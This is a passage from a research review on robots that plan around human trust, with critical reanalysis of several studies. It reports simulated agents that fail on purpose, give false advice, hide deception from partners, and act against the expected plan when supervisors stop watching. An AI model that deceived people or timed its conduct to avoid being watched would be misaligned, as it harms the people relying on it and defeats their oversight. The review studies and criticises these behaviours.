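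### Gains with people and gains in simulation

In experiments with people, robots that used a model of trust scored higher when they started with low-risk objects or asked for help with hard ones, but in both cases they were compared with a weak alternative. These experiments have not yet shown that the gains depend on tracking each person's trust from moment to moment.

The evidence that planning around trust helps when a robot often fails comes only from simulation. Chen and colleagues simulated a table-clearing robot that would drop the glass nine times in ten. The robot reached for the glass first, because people are most likely to step in at the start. They then let the robot fail on purpose with any object and reduced the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3. Under the best policy, the robot sometimes dropped bottles to make an overly trusting person more careful before it reached for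 the glass.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a policy that tried to maximise trust. The difference is only 0.06 standard deviations, and it is statistically significant (p < 0.001) because there were so many runs. The advantage also assumes that real people react to a dropped bottle as the fitted model predicts. Akash and colleagues tested a gentler way to reduce excessive trust with human participants, by showing them more evidence, but their results cannot separate the benefit of the evidence from the benefit of choosing when to show it.

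Other planners, such as the card-game adviser that Yu and colleagues trained, have been tested only with simulated partners. Mangalindan and colleagues offer their hospital model of trust repair as groundwork for a policy, but they have not tested one.

Even the robot without a trust variable was compared with the strongest alternatives only in simulation. One of them was LinUCB, a method that learns which choice works best in each situation but does not plan ahead. With simulated expert operators, the robot's learned policy explored 232 m², LinUCB 224 and the threshold rule 199. With simulated novices, the figures were 217, 206 and 190. The learned policy's lead over LinUCB was much smaller than its lead over the threshold rule. The simulated operators also responded to every alert immediately, while the real ones were often busy checking images.

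## How can a robot manage trust across a series of tasks?

The table-clearing robot has one job and plans every movement around the person's trust. A robot that works for the same supervisor for months has many jobs, each with its own map, objects and actions. A single planning problem that combined all these jobs with every level of trust would soon be too large to solve.

Zahedi and Sreedharan therefore split the problem into two levels. At the lower level, an ordinary planning program finds a few plans for each task. At the higher level, the robot chooses which kind of plan to run by solving an MDP whose states are the supervisor's levels of trust. With four tasks and four levels of trust, the lower level took about 0.01 seconds to solve and the higher level about 0.2 seconds.

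The split relies on the assumption that tasks are independent, so nothing except trust carries over from one to the next. Each level of trust is also tied to one fixed task, as when a supervisor gives a robot different jobs once they trust it more.

### Three plans for each task

The robot and its supervisor can have different ideas of the same task. In search and rescue, according to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), they may start with the same model of the task and drift apart as the robot's better sensors collect new information. The supervisor then expects one plan while the robot knows of a cheaper one. The explicability score measures the difference:

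explicability score = −(distance between the robot's plan and the expected plan).

The distance is usually the extra cost the supervisor sees in the robot's plan compared with the plan they expected. If they expect a 13-step route and the robot takes a 19-step one, the score is −6. A perfect score is 0, and a plan that looks impossible to the supervisor scores minus infinity.

For each task, the robot considers three plans:

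- The explicable plan has a perfect score. If several plans do, the robot takes the one that costs it least.
- The cheapest plan costs the robot least, whatever the supervisor expects.
- The balanced plan gives up some explicability to save some of the cost.

An explanation can also make a plan explicable. If the robot tells the supervisor that a corridor is blocked, the supervisor will expect the detour. The robot then has to communicate, but it doesn't have to take a longer route.

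### How trust moves between levels

After an explicable plan, trust always rises by one level, unless it is already at the top. After any other plan, the result depends on whether the supervisor watched. Let ω be the probability that they watch at their present level of trust, and let *m* be the probability that someone who sees the plan keeps the trust they had. The value of *m* increases with the explicability score. Then

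probability that trust rises = 1 − ω

probability that trust stays the same = ω × *m*

probability that trust falls = ω × (1 − *m*).

As in the earlier example with two levels of trust, a robot that isn't watched gains trust whichever plan it runs, unless trust is already at the top level.

The average cost of a plan also depends on ω:

average cost = (1 − ω) × cost of the whole plan + ω × cost if the supervisor watches.

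A supervisor who watches an unexpected plan will stop it at some point. The cost is then that of the actions the robot has already taken, plus a penalty for not reaching the goal.

### The four-level case

For their main demonstration, Zahedi and Sreedharan set the probability that the supervisor watches to 1, 0.74, 0.49 and 0.24, from the lowest level of trust to the highest. They also set *m* to 0 for the lowest-cost plan, so a supervisor who sees it loses trust. The table shows the results for that plan. The costs in the last column come from the earlier two-level example, in which the explicable plan costs 14, and the lowest-cost plan costs 10 if unwatched and 16 if the supervisor stops it.

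| Level of trust | Supervisor watches | Trust rises | Trust falls | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 1.00 | 0 | – | 16.00 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 14.44 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 12.94 |
| 4 (highest) | 0.24 | – | 0.24 | 11.44 |

At the two lowest trust levels, the robot should follow the explicable plan, which has a lower average cost and always raises trust. A robot that always ran the plan with the lowest execution cost would eventually fall to the lowest level and stay there, because the supervisor always watches at that level.

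At trust level 3, the explicable plan is better when the discount factor is above about 0.6, and the lowest-cost plan is better below that. The lowest-cost plan saves 1.06 immediately, but in 49% of cases trust falls to level 2 instead of rising to level 4, as it would have under the explicable plan. With a discount factor of 0.9, being at level 2 instead of level 4 adds about 4 to the robot's long-run cost. The average loss is therefore 0.9 × 0.49 × 4, or about 1.8, which is more than the plan saves. With a discount factor of 0.5, the average loss is only about 0.8, which is less than the plan saves.

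At level 4, the robot should run the lowest-cost plan in both cases. If the robot starts at the lowest level and the discount factor is 0.9, the best policy has a total cost of about 125, compared with 140 for always following the explicable plan and 160 for always running the lowest-cost plan.

Under the best policy, the robot keeps switching between plans. It follows the most efficient plan until the supervisor catches it and trust drops to level 3, then restores trust with a single explicable plan and goes back to the most efficient one. In the long run, the supervisor stops about one task in five. A real supervisor would probably notice the pattern, but the model tracks only the current level of trust.

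### A rover on Mars

In Zahedi and Sreedharan's demonstration, a rover collects samples for an astronaut. The rover can carry soil, rock and metal at the same time, but the astronaut thinks it must empty its store before taking each new sample. In the first task, the rover has to report on metal from two places. The explicable plan takes seven steps, while the optimal plan takes six because it leaves out the unnecessary emptying. An astronaut who saw the six-step plan would think the rover was attempting something impossible.

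With the monitoring probabilities in the table above, the computed policy follows the explicable plan at the three lowest levels of trust and the lowest-cost plan at the highest. Starting from the lowest level, its discounted cost is 179.34, which is 57% lower than the 415.89 for a rover that always follows the explicable plan.

The two policies are identical until trust reaches its highest level, which takes three tasks, so all of the saving comes from what the rover does afterwards. Zahedi and Sreedharan write that a supervisor with this much trust will probably never watch the rover, but under their own numbers the supervisor watches about one task in four. The same equations produced both the policy and the estimated saving, so the estimate shows what the policy would save if people behaved as the model assumes.

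### The experiment with 79 students

Zahedi and Sreedharan tested how people react by having 79 students supervise a simulated office robot for ten rounds. In each round, students chose between watching the robot and labelling images, for the same points as in the monitoring study described at the start. They also got 100 points if the robot reached its goal, and 50 for stopping it when it seemed to be doing something wrong. After each round, they answered Muir's four questions, and their trust score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, determined which of four tasks the robot did next.

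The students saw a different map from the robot's, so its optimal plan was never the one they expected. With one of the four groups, the robot always followed the explicable plan. With another it always followed the optimal plan, and with a third it chose between the two at random. With the fourth group, the trust-aware robot followed the explicable plan at the two lower levels of trust and the optimal plan at the two higher ones. Zahedi and Sreedharan had found that most settings of the model's parameters led to this policy in the office tasks. Neither the office experiment nor the rover demonstration used balanced plans.

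| Robot's policy | Students assigned | Students analysed | Average trust in the last round | Effect size of the change from round 1 to round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-aware | 24 | 18 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Always explicable | 18 | 10 | – | 1.59 |
| Random | 20 | 11 | 0.546 | −0.05 |
| Always cheapest | 17 | 13 | 0.385 | −0.05 |

Zahedi and Sreedharan do not state how many students they analysed in each group, but their statistical tests imply the numbers in the third column. Final trust was higher with the trust-aware robot than with the random one (p = 0.032) or the always-cheapest one (p = 0.0008). Both tests were one-sided. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06 for the comparison with the random robot.

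Measured by effect size, trust rose almost twice as much with the always-explicable robot as with the trust-aware one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.149), and Zahedi and Sreedharan take this to mean that the trust-aware robot builds trust about as well. But with only 10 and 18 people in the two groups, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

### Who was left out

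Zahedi and Sreedharan excluded from the analysis the third of students who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, because they had seen too little of its behaviour to judge it. But a trust-aware robot is supposed to reach the point where people stop watching it, so this rule removes the students with whom the robot may have worked best.

The rule also removed people who played the game well. Someone who would always stop a failing robot earns more by labelling than by watching whenever they think the robot has more than a 60% chance of success. If the robot's map was correct, as the model assumes, the robot would always have succeeded when left alone, so never watching would have earned the highest score.

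The exclusions removed 45% of the random group but only 25% of the trust-aware group. If the people who seldom watched mostly had high trust, which seems likely, excluding them lowered the random group's average more and made the trust-aware robot look better by comparison.

### A result the model does not predict

The model also predicts how much trust each policy should earn. Suppose each level of trust counts as the midpoint of its quarter of the scale, and people watch the robot with the same probabilities as in the rover demonstration. The trust-aware policy then settles at an average of 0.74, which happens to match what the students reported. The random policy settles at 0.79. It should earn more trust in the long run because it often follows the explicable plan when trust is already high, which the trust-aware policy never does. Even if everyone started at the lowest level, average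 trust would be about equal under the two policies after ten rounds.

The students reported far less trust than this in the random robot, at 0.546. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the trust-aware policy earns more trust than random choice, but it contradicts the rules Zahedi and Sreedharan used to derive the policy.

The exclusions may explain part of the gap. People who already trust a robot may also forgive a strange plan more easily. Zahedi and Sreedharan expect such people to stop the robot less often, but *m* in their transition rule depends only on the plan. The tasks may matter too. In the first three, the optimal plan looked impossible on the students' map. In the fourth, which only students at the highest level of trust saw, it looked possible but six steps longer than necessary. The trust-aware robot took its optimal plans only in the third and fourth tasks, whereas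 the random robot also showed impossible-looking plans to students who trusted it little.

### Checking the costs

The paper's other main result is that the trust-aware robot had a lower average cost than the always-explicable robot. Cost is the sum of the robot's plan costs and about 3 for each round that a student spent watching. It averaged 156 for the trust-aware robot (standard deviation 41) and 3,170 for the always-explicable robot (standard deviation 4,045), with a reported test statistic of t = 9.63.

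These numbers are inconsistent. With 10 and 18 students, the printed averages and standard deviations give a t of about 3.2. The larger standard deviation is probably wrong. The highest cost of an explicable plan is 500, so the total over ten rounds can't exceed about 5,030, and a group of ten with an average of 3,170 can't have a standard deviation much above 2,500. A standard deviation of 1,348 would be possible and would give a t of 9.63. The printed figure is three times that, as it would be if someone forgot to divide by nine (one less than the number of students) before taking the square root. The conference version by Zahedi and Sreedharan has the same numbers.

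The difference in cost is therefore probably real, but nearly all of it comes from one task. In the first three tasks, the explicable plans have costs of 8, 12 and 17, compared with 6, 6 and 8 for the lowest-cost plans. In the fourth, the explicable plan has a cost of 500 and the lowest-cost plan 19, apparently because the expected route runs through rubble that the students' map did not show. Students got the fourth task only when their trust was high. The always-explicable robot had a high total cost because it earned enough trust to be given that task in about six of the ten rounds on average.

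If the explicable plan in the fourth task had cost 38, twice as much as the lowest-cost plan, the always-explicable robot's average would have been about 300. That is still roughly double the trust-aware robot's 156, but far less than twenty times as much. A fairer comparison would give every group the same tasks.

Zahedi and Sreedharan do not report a test comparing the trust-aware robot's cost with that of the always-cheapest robot, which may have been even lower. At the two lowest levels of trust, ten of the always-cheapest robot's plans cost 60, and constant watching adds only 30. The cost measure, as they describe it, also leaves out the planning model's penalty for tasks that students stopped.

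Changing the office might lower the robot's costs more than managing trust would. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* discusses redesigning a robot's surroundings to make explicable plans easier, including over repeated interactions. On the students' map, the expected route in the fourth task costs 13. Clearing the rubble would presumably lower the robot's cost for that route to about the same, compared with 19 for its own detour, so the robot would have no reason to take an unexpected route.

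### How often people really watch

The assumed probabilities of watching can be compared with how often people watched. *Modeling the Interplay between Human Trust and Monitoring* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2022) first reported that study of 62 students, who came from a larger experiment with the same rules and tasks, apparently the one described here. Zahedi and Sreedharan later repeated the estimate without the trust-aware group, so that their own policy could not influence it.

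| Level of trust | Assumed for the rover | 62 students | Without the trust-aware group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 1.00 | 0.673 | 0.721 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.628 | 0.638 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.565 | 0.523 |
| 4 (highest) | 0.24 | 0.282 | 0.233 |

The assumption is close for the top trust level and fairly close for the third, but it overestimates how often people with little trust watch the robot. This error matters most at the lowest level. If people at that level watch only 67% of the time, a robot that runs the most efficient plan gains trust a third of the time and no longer gets stuck. Zahedi and Sreedharan found that the measured probabilities led to the same policy as the assumed ones in the office tasks, so the planner does not seem to need precise values.

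The measured probabilities are a poor guide to what one person will do next. Zahedi set aside 12% of the 558 observations, about 67 choices, to test the four-level model. Its log-likelihood on them was −43.4, and a model that used the exact trust score did slightly worse, at −44.6. Coin tosses would have scored −46.4. On average, the four-level model gave a student's actual choice a probability of about 52%. That may be enough to choose a policy for a group of supervisors, but it is a weak basis for deciding whether a robot can safely surprise a particular one.

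### When an expected plan or a success earns no trust

In the model, an explicable plan always raises trust. Zahedi points out that a person may expect the robot to do badly, in which case doing what they expect only confirms their low opinion. Zahedi suggests that to build trust, a plan should both match the person's expectations and be likely to meet their standard.

Treating an explained plan as an explicable one is also questionable. Someone with little trust may hear an explanation as an excuse, or as a sign that the robot is confused. The robot might then have to earn some trust before its explanations work, but the model would have it explain itself when trust is low. In an experiment in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), people's trust in a conventional planning program rose from 5.68 to 6.27 on a seven-point scale, which the paper attributes to the program's correct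 plans. Adding explanations to a language model's plans did not significantly change trust.

The assumption about unwatched success is the hardest to defend. In the office experiment, students who labelled images learned afterwards whether the robot had reached its goal, so they had some reason to trust it more. But a success may have to be impressive to raise trust. In the grocery-shelf study by Mangalindan and colleagues, a success with a hard object turned low trust into high trust with an estimated probability of 0.64, though with a large standard error of 0.27. For an easy object, the estimate was 0, even though the supervisors were watching. If seeing a robot succeed at an easy task does not restore trust, hearing about it probably does not raise trust by a whole level.

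People may also trust the robot from the start, as in the evacuation experiments. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that 82% of their supervisors started with high trust, whereas the rover's saving was calculated for trust that starts at the lowest level.

### If the robot is wrong

Zahedi and Sreedharan also assume that the robot's own model of the task is correct, in which case an unwatched robot does no harm and complete trust is warranted. They acknowledge that the model will sometimes be wrong, and suggest that the robot could allow for a small probability of failing when nobody is watching. Designers could attach a large penalty and a rapid loss of trust to such failures. With a suitable penalty, they argue, the robot would not build complete trust that it does not deserve. They compare this to the off-switch game, a model in which a robot that is unsure what people want has a reason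 to let them switch it off.

They did not test the remedy, but the four-level example gives a rough idea of how large the penalty must be. If only the lowest-cost plan can fail unseen, and we ignore any further loss of trust, a robot at the top level switches to the explicable plan once the probability of failure times the penalty exceeds about 3.4. If the lowest-cost plan fails 5% of the time, the penalty must be above 67, about four times the robot's cost of being caught.

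The robot also needs a rough estimate of how often it is wrong. A robot that learned its map by statistical methods may have a usable one, but a robot that is confidently mistaken will put the probability of failure near zero, so the penalty will hardly affect its behavior.

If the explicable plan can fail too, the robot has good reason to keep the supervisor watching. But an explicable plan always raises trust, so the robot can only get the supervisor to watch more by being seen doing something strange. The model has no action for telling the supervisor that a task is uncertain and worth watching.

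### If the robot cannot see trust

In the experiment, the robot knew each student's trust because the student had just filled in a questionnaire. Zahedi and Sreedharan say the natural next step is a POMDP version.

Later planners treat trust, or something like it, as hidden, but none has the robot choose between an explicable plan and a more efficient one for a supervisor whose trust it has to infer. The merging car of Mun and colleagues comes closest, since it weighs behaving predictably against reaching its own goal. The robot of Mangalindan and colleagues decides when to ask for help, and the car in the driving study by Yu and colleagues decides which route to take.

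In the four-level example, suppose a robot with such a planner knows only that trust is at level 3 or level 4, and the discount factor is 0.9. Following the explicable plan wastes about 2.1 if trust is at level 4, and running the most efficient plan loses about 0.7 if trust is at level 3. If the robot will learn the true level after this task, it should run the most efficient plan whenever level 4 is more than 25% likely.

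The robot would seldom change that decision after observing the supervisor. If the two levels start out equally likely, the probability of level 4 rises to 0.60 when the supervisor looks away and falls to 0.33 when the supervisor watches, before any change in trust. The robot would choose the plan that takes the least effort in both cases, so a supervisor who wanted the expected behaviour could not get it by watching once.

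## Does planning around trust lead machines to manipulate people?

A planner that predicts how its actions will affect a person's trust can choose actions in order to change that trust. This can be harmless, as when the table-clearing robot moved the bottles first, and the people who then trusted it with the glass had seen it do good work. But similar planning has also led machines to fail deliberately and give false advice, though no designer asked for either.

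### Failing on purpose

The clearest case is the simulation by Chen and colleagues in which the robot would break the glass nine times in ten. If the person lets the robot move the can, they probably trust it too much, so the robot drops bottles on purpose before it reaches for the glass. If the person steps in when the robot goes to move the can, their trust is already low and the robot has no reason to fail deliberately.

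A robot that maximises trust starts with the glass instead. People are most likely to step in at the start, so they probably won't see the robot fail. If they do see it fail, they have less trust to lose. This robot averaged −1.65 points, compared with −1.36 for the one that sometimes fails on purpose.

An uninterrupted attempt at the glass earns 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average. Each bottle is worth only 0.3 points in this simulation, so dropping all three loses at most 0.9 points. Dropping them is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to protect the glass. With the original reward of 1 point per bottle, the increase would have to be 38 percentage points.

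Chen and colleagues describe this as calibrating trust. In the policy's favour, the robot handles the glass badly, and the person wants to avoid a breakage as much as the designers do. But the robot handles bottles well, and dropping them deliberately suggests that it doesn't. The person's trust becomes more accurate for the glass and less accurate for the bottles. A model with a single trust score cannot represent this difference.

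One test for manipulation is whether the influence would still work if the person understood it. Moving the bottles first largely passes, because the successes are real even if the person knows why the robot chose that order. Deliberate failure does not pass, because someone who knows that the robot dropped a bottle on purpose learns nothing about its skill.

The deception was also unnecessary. Chen and colleagues point out that their robot arm cannot speak, but it could be honest without speaking. In their model, the robot must reach for every object. If it could leave the glass for the person and move everything else properly, its score could never fall below zero, which is better than −1.36. The planner chose to fail deliberately from a list of actions that did not include this honest alternative. Designers can also consider making robots open about their limits. *Trust regulation in Social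 Robotics* (2023) tested transparency alongside deliberate violations as ways to adjust trust.

Nobody in these studies worked with a robot that failed on purpose. If people judge each task separately, as in the model by Soh and colleagues, seeing a robot drop bottles might not make them much more likely to protect a glass.

### Advice for people who do the opposite

In 2021, Guo and colleagues simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. The robot enters each site first and advises the person whether to wear protective gear. Putting on the gear takes time, but a threat can badly hurt someone without it. Weighted together, health loss and time give these costs:

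| | Person wears gear | Person goes without |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | 61 | 110 |
| **No threat** | 50 | 6 |

The gear is therefore worth wearing when the chance of a threat is above about 47%.

Guo and colleagues compared two models of how a person responds to a robot's advice. In both, the person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust. When they don't follow it, they ignore it and use their own judgement in the disuse model, or do the opposite of what the robot recommends in the reverse-psychology model.

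Suppose the person's trust is one third and the chance of a threat is 6%, so the right advice is to go without gear. The next table shows the average cost of each recommendation. It assumes that the person also estimates the chance of a threat at 6% from their own information, so they wear gear 6% of the time when they decide for themselves.

| Robot's advice | Person otherwise does the opposite | Person otherwise uses their own judgement |
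|---|---|---|
| Go without gear (good advice) | 37.9 | 13.8 |
| Wear gear (bad advice) | 25.1 | 26.6 |

If people who distrust the robot use their own judgement, its advice matters only when they follow it, so good advice is better. If they instead do the opposite of what it advises, bad advice reduces the cost by 12.8.

Bad advice also makes the person easier to control in the next round. The robot's warning will probably turn out to be wrong, which lowers trust and makes the person more likely to do the opposite again. Someone who always does the opposite is as easy to steer as someone who always obeys. When trust is exactly one half, the computed policy favours bad advice, because a failure adds twice as much to the trust totals as a success and so moves trust away from one half faster.

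Guo and colleagues ran each version of the mission 10,000 times. The table gives average scores for a robot with accurate sensors and a person whose trust starts at 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

| What the robot is rewarded for | What it assumes distrustful people do | Score if they do the opposite | Score if they use their own judgement | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission only | The opposite | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
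| Mission only | Use their own judgement | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |
| Mission and trust | The opposite | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Mission and trust | Use their own judgement | −877 | −713 | 0.48 |

A robot that uses reverse psychology scores 110 points more than one that assumes people use their own judgement if people do the opposite of what it recommends, but 98 points less if they use their own judgement. A designer who had to choose one assumption would gain from reverse psychology only if more than about 47% of people did the opposite. The evidence that Guo and colleagues cite for such behaviour comes from people dealing with other people, and they tested neither model on participants.

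In this mission, the planner gives false advice even though the person and the robot have the same goal, so a shared goal does not guarantee honest advice. It does so because, in its model, false advice can steer people. In the disuse model, people have their own judgement, so the planner has no incentive to mislead them.

### Paying the robot to earn trust

Guo and colleagues proposed a correction, shown in the lower half of the table. The robot receives a bonus whenever its advice turns out to be right, which is also when trust rises. With many sites left, the robot then gives good advice at most levels of trust, even if it assumes that distrustful people do the opposite of what it advises.

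When trust starts low and people do the opposite, the corrective bonus reduces the average score from −768 to −833. It raises final trust from 0.22 to 0.35, which is barely above where trust started. When trust starts at 0.67, the bonus lowers the average score by only about 3 points.

At the last site, the robot goes back to giving false advice when trust is low. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the lack of future rounds, but their bonus also shrinks during the mission, from about 30 points at the first site to 0.04 at the fifteenth. In the example with a 6% danger, false advice saves 12.8 points, so a bonus of 0.04 is too small to prevent it. A constant bonus of 15 would have prevented it.

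A bonus for being right can also discourage sensible warnings. Suppose an unprotected person who meets a threat loses 1,000 points of health instead of 100. If the chance of danger is 6%, the average loss is 50.7 with protective gear and 66.2 without it, so the robot should recommend the gear. But that warning will look wrong 94% of the time. With the bonus at its initial level, advising a fully trusting person to go without gear raises the robot's expected bonus by about 27 points and lowers its expected mission score by only 16. A robot rewarded this way would tell people they didn't need gear, which would usually be right but would occasionally lead to disaster.

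### A limit on what trust can cost

Guo and colleagues did not say in 2021 how large such a bonus should be. In their 2023 paper, they derived a way to choose its size so that the mission loses no more than a set amount. They used reward shaping, a machine-learning technique that adds an extra reward to guide a machine's behaviour.

The designer first gives every state a number Φ, called its potential. Here a higher potential means that the person has had more good experience with the robot. Each step then earns

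extra reward = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state),

where γ is the discount factor. Over two rounds, from state *s*₁ through *s*₂ to *s*₃, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] = γ²Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₁).

The middle state's terms cancel. Over *N* rounds, the terms for every state except the first and last also cancel, leaving γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(*s*₁). The robot's actions can't change the starting state, so the extra reward can influence its choices only through the final state.

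Now let *A* be the best policy for the mission alone and *B* the best policy once the extra reward is included. Let *V* be a policy's average mission reward and *F* the average potential of its final state. Because *B* has the highest total,

*V*(*B*) + γᴺ*F*(*B*) ≥ *V*(*A*) + γᴺ*F*(*A*).

Rearranging gives the most that the mission can lose:

*V*(*A*) − *V*(*B*) ≤ γᴺ × [*F*(*B*) − *F*(*A*)].

If the designer chooses Φ so that the right-hand side cannot exceed some amount ε, the loss cannot exceed ε either.

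In the search mission, Guo and colleagues made Φ proportional to α, the Beta model's running total of good experience. If there are ten sites, the discount factor is 0.9 and the designer accepts a loss of 30 points, good advice earns about 7.7 points more than bad advice in each round.

Because only the final state matters, this scheme gives the robot the same incentive as a single reward for the good experience the person has had by the end. Unlike the 2021 bonus, the incentive therefore doesn't fade in the last round, but it may still be too small. In the ten-site example with a 6% danger, the robot would give good advice at the last site only if trust was above about 0.41. With an accepted loss of 300, it would do so at any level of trust.

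The simulation showed the same pattern at the first site. Without the extra reward, the robot switched from good to bad advice as trust fell below about one half. An accepted loss of 30 widened the range in which it gave good advice, and an accepted loss of 300 made it give good advice in most cases. But 300 is a very loose limit, because a ten-site mission has a discounted cost of only about 330 at the 2021 mission's average of about 50 points per site.

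The theorem limits the loss to the mission, but it doesn't require the robot to be honest. Guo and colleagues note that a designer could instead reward the robot for moving a person's trust towards a chosen level. If the person's trust was above that level, the robot could earn the extra reward by giving bad advice.

### Deception that leaves trust intact

The card-game adviser that Yu and colleagues trained shows what can happen when a robot is rewarded for trust and not for honesty. In the game, an opponent puts cards face down and says what they are. The robot knows whether the opponent is cheating and advises a simulated human partner whether to challenge. The partner tends to reject the advice when trust is low.

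Suppose the opponent is cheating and the robot advises a distrustful partner not to challenge. The partner challenges anyway, the team benefits, and the cards reveal that the advice was bad. If the opponent is honest, the robot can advise a challenge that it expects the partner to reject. The cards then stay face down, and the partner never learns that the advice was bad. The table shows how often such false advice succeeded.

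| What the robot was rewarded for | Opponent cheating: advice exposed | Opponent honest: advice stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Team score | 3,484 | 454 |
| Team score and trust | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| Team score, and trust only when trust was low | 192 | 1,468 |

The last version, which Yu and colleagues recommend, reduced successful false advice by 58%. But the number of hidden cases more than tripled, and their share of the total rose from 12% to 88%. In the simulation, trust changes only when the partner challenges and the cards are turned over, so undetected deception doesn't lower it. The counts are not exact rates, because low trust may have occurred a different number of times under each policy.

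The recommended version also did worse at the game when trust was low. The partner made the right decision 42% of the time, compared with 73% when the robot was rewarded only for the team's score and 53% when its advice was random. Yu and colleagues see this weaker performance as a trade-off for keeping trust. They plan to test the results with people.

### Exploiting the assumption of good faith

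In the search mission and the card game, the robot works towards its partner's goal. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* considers what happens when the robot and the person have partly different goals and the person doesn't know the robot's. Here, trust means only that the person assumes the robot's actions are not meant to influence them.

In the paper's main example, a person and a robot set a table over two rounds. Only one of them can carry plates in each round, up to two at most. Each gains 1 point for every plate on the table and loses points for the effort of carrying. The robot loses 0.2 times the square of the number of plates it carries, and the person loses 0.25 times the square. Both want a full table, but each would prefer that the other carry the plates.

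If the person knows that the robot's cost factor is 0.2, the robot carries two plates in each round. It earns 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and the person earns 4. If the robot instead brings only one plate in the first round, a trusting person concludes that its cost factor is at least 1/3, because a robot that is not trying to influence anyone would carry a second plate if the extra effort, three times its cost factor, were less than 1. In the next round, the person carries two plates and the robot carries none. The robot's payoff rises to 2.8 and the person's falls to 2.

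A perfectly rational person would consider that the robot might be misleading them. Whether this protects them depends on what they already know about the robot's costs. If they have good reason to expect low costs, one plate doesn't convince them otherwise, and the robot has to carry all four. If they have almost no idea what those costs are, they carry the two plates anyway, so suspicion alone does little to protect them.

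Misleading behaviour doesn't always leave the person worse off. In a second simulation, a person and a robot pushed a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled it the wrong way, which convinced the simulated person to take over. Both scored better overall because the table ended up closer to the goal. When the robot's model of how the simulated person learned from its actions was wrong, the strategy could do worse than straightforward help.

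Losey and Sadigh also tested the idea with ten people, who used a keyboard to balance a pendulum on a simulated cart. One version of the robot always helped, while the other pushed the pendulum off balance at the start to make people more involved. Participants controlled the cart for longer with the misleading robot (p < 0.001), but the pendulum stayed upright for less time (p < 0.05).

Participants rated their understanding of the two robots about equally, averaging 5.45 for the helpful one and 5.05 for the misleading one on a seven-point scale. But their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright averaged 5.60 for the helpful robot and only 3.45 for the misleading one. They had mostly drawn the wrong conclusion about the misleading robot without noticing. They were partly right, because one of the two questions behind that score was about whether the robot's objective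 differed from theirs, and the misleading robot also aimed to make them do more of the work.

The extra effort is weaker evidence of manipulation. A robot that unbalances a pendulum makes the task harder, so people may have worked more for that reason, whatever they believed about the robot's goals. The misleading robot also followed a simple fixed rule inspired by the theory instead of planning around each person's beliefs.

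Losey and Sadigh suggest that such behaviour could help in rehabilitation, where patients may do too little if a robot helps too much. This is a good reason for the robot to help less, but it doesn't need to deceive the patient to do so. A therapist could explain that the robot will hold back to make the patient work, and the exercise would still be effective.

### Disclosure and consent

Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, distinguish manipulation that designers build into a robot's objectives, such as getting people to comply, from manipulation that emerges unintentionally in use. The reverse-psychology policy is unintended manipulation, since its designers asked only for a fast and safe mission. The problem would not be visible in the robot's stated objective, so finding it requires checking what the resulting policy does at each level of trust,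 especially low ones.

Planning to keep trust high can favour dishonesty. According to estimates from Mangalindan and colleagues' hospital experiment, a robot that had just failed would maximise its chance of high trust by denying responsibility if it was fairly sure that trust was still high, and by giving a long explanation if it was fairly sure that trust was low. A planner with this goal would avoid deceptive denials only if its designers ruled them out.

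Telling people that a machine might deceive them can lower their trust in it. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) studied displays that vehicles use to communicate with people outside them. Participants who knew that the display might deceive them trusted it significantly less, whether or not it did. Lower trust is reasonable if the display can deceive. But a robot rewarded for trust could then gain more reward by not disclosing this, so requiring disclosure is safer than leaving it to the planner.

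Peng and colleagues criticise deliberately unpredictable cars for "strategic dishonesty", but the nudging car they designed also bluffs. In theory, a driver who knows the car's public rule for signalling would still choose to wait, so the method passes the test of working even when people know about it. But real drivers won't have read the rule, and as they learn how often the car bluffs, they may stop waiting for it.

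It is easier to get consent from a patient, who can agree to a robot's methods before treatment starts, than from a driver who meets an automated car at a junction. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) argues that with social robots, consent may be hard to obtain even when people have time and information.

People may also enjoy being deceived. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), a robot playfully deceived people while handing them something, much as Turkish ice-cream sellers do. Participants found this more enjoyable than a normal handover and rated the robot slightly more competent, but also less reliable, transparent, ethical and benevolent. A planner that tracked only trust in the robot's competence would have counted the deception as a success.

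Mun and colleagues' human study of merging cars measured more directly how unpredictability affects people. Median comfort was 5 out of 7 with the predictable car, 2 with the unpredictable one and 4 with the one that switched between the two behaviors. People also took advantage of the predictable car, making more progress in their lane as they learned that it would give way. An earlier paper, *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), similarly found that existing methods of influence worked for a few encounters and then failed as people adapted.

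The predictable car in the human study was one that gave way, so these results don't show that a car has to be unpredictable to keep its influence. Mun and colleagues tested a predictably assertive car only in simulation, where drivers blocked it about as much as the one that gave way. They had programmed the simulated drivers to become aggressive towards any predictable car and cautious towards an unpredictable one, so this result follows largely from that assumption. A real driver might well give way to a car that openly and consistently takes its turn.

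## Do the models hold for AI advisers and for use over weeks?

A robot that clears a table acts unless somebody stops it. An AI adviser has no effect until the person acts on its advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, describe this kind of interaction as a loop:

1. The person reads a problem and makes their own decision.
2. The AI gives its answer and its confidence in that answer.
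3. The person keeps or changes their decision.
4. The person learns the correct answer.
5. Their trust in the AI changes, which affects how they treat its next answer.

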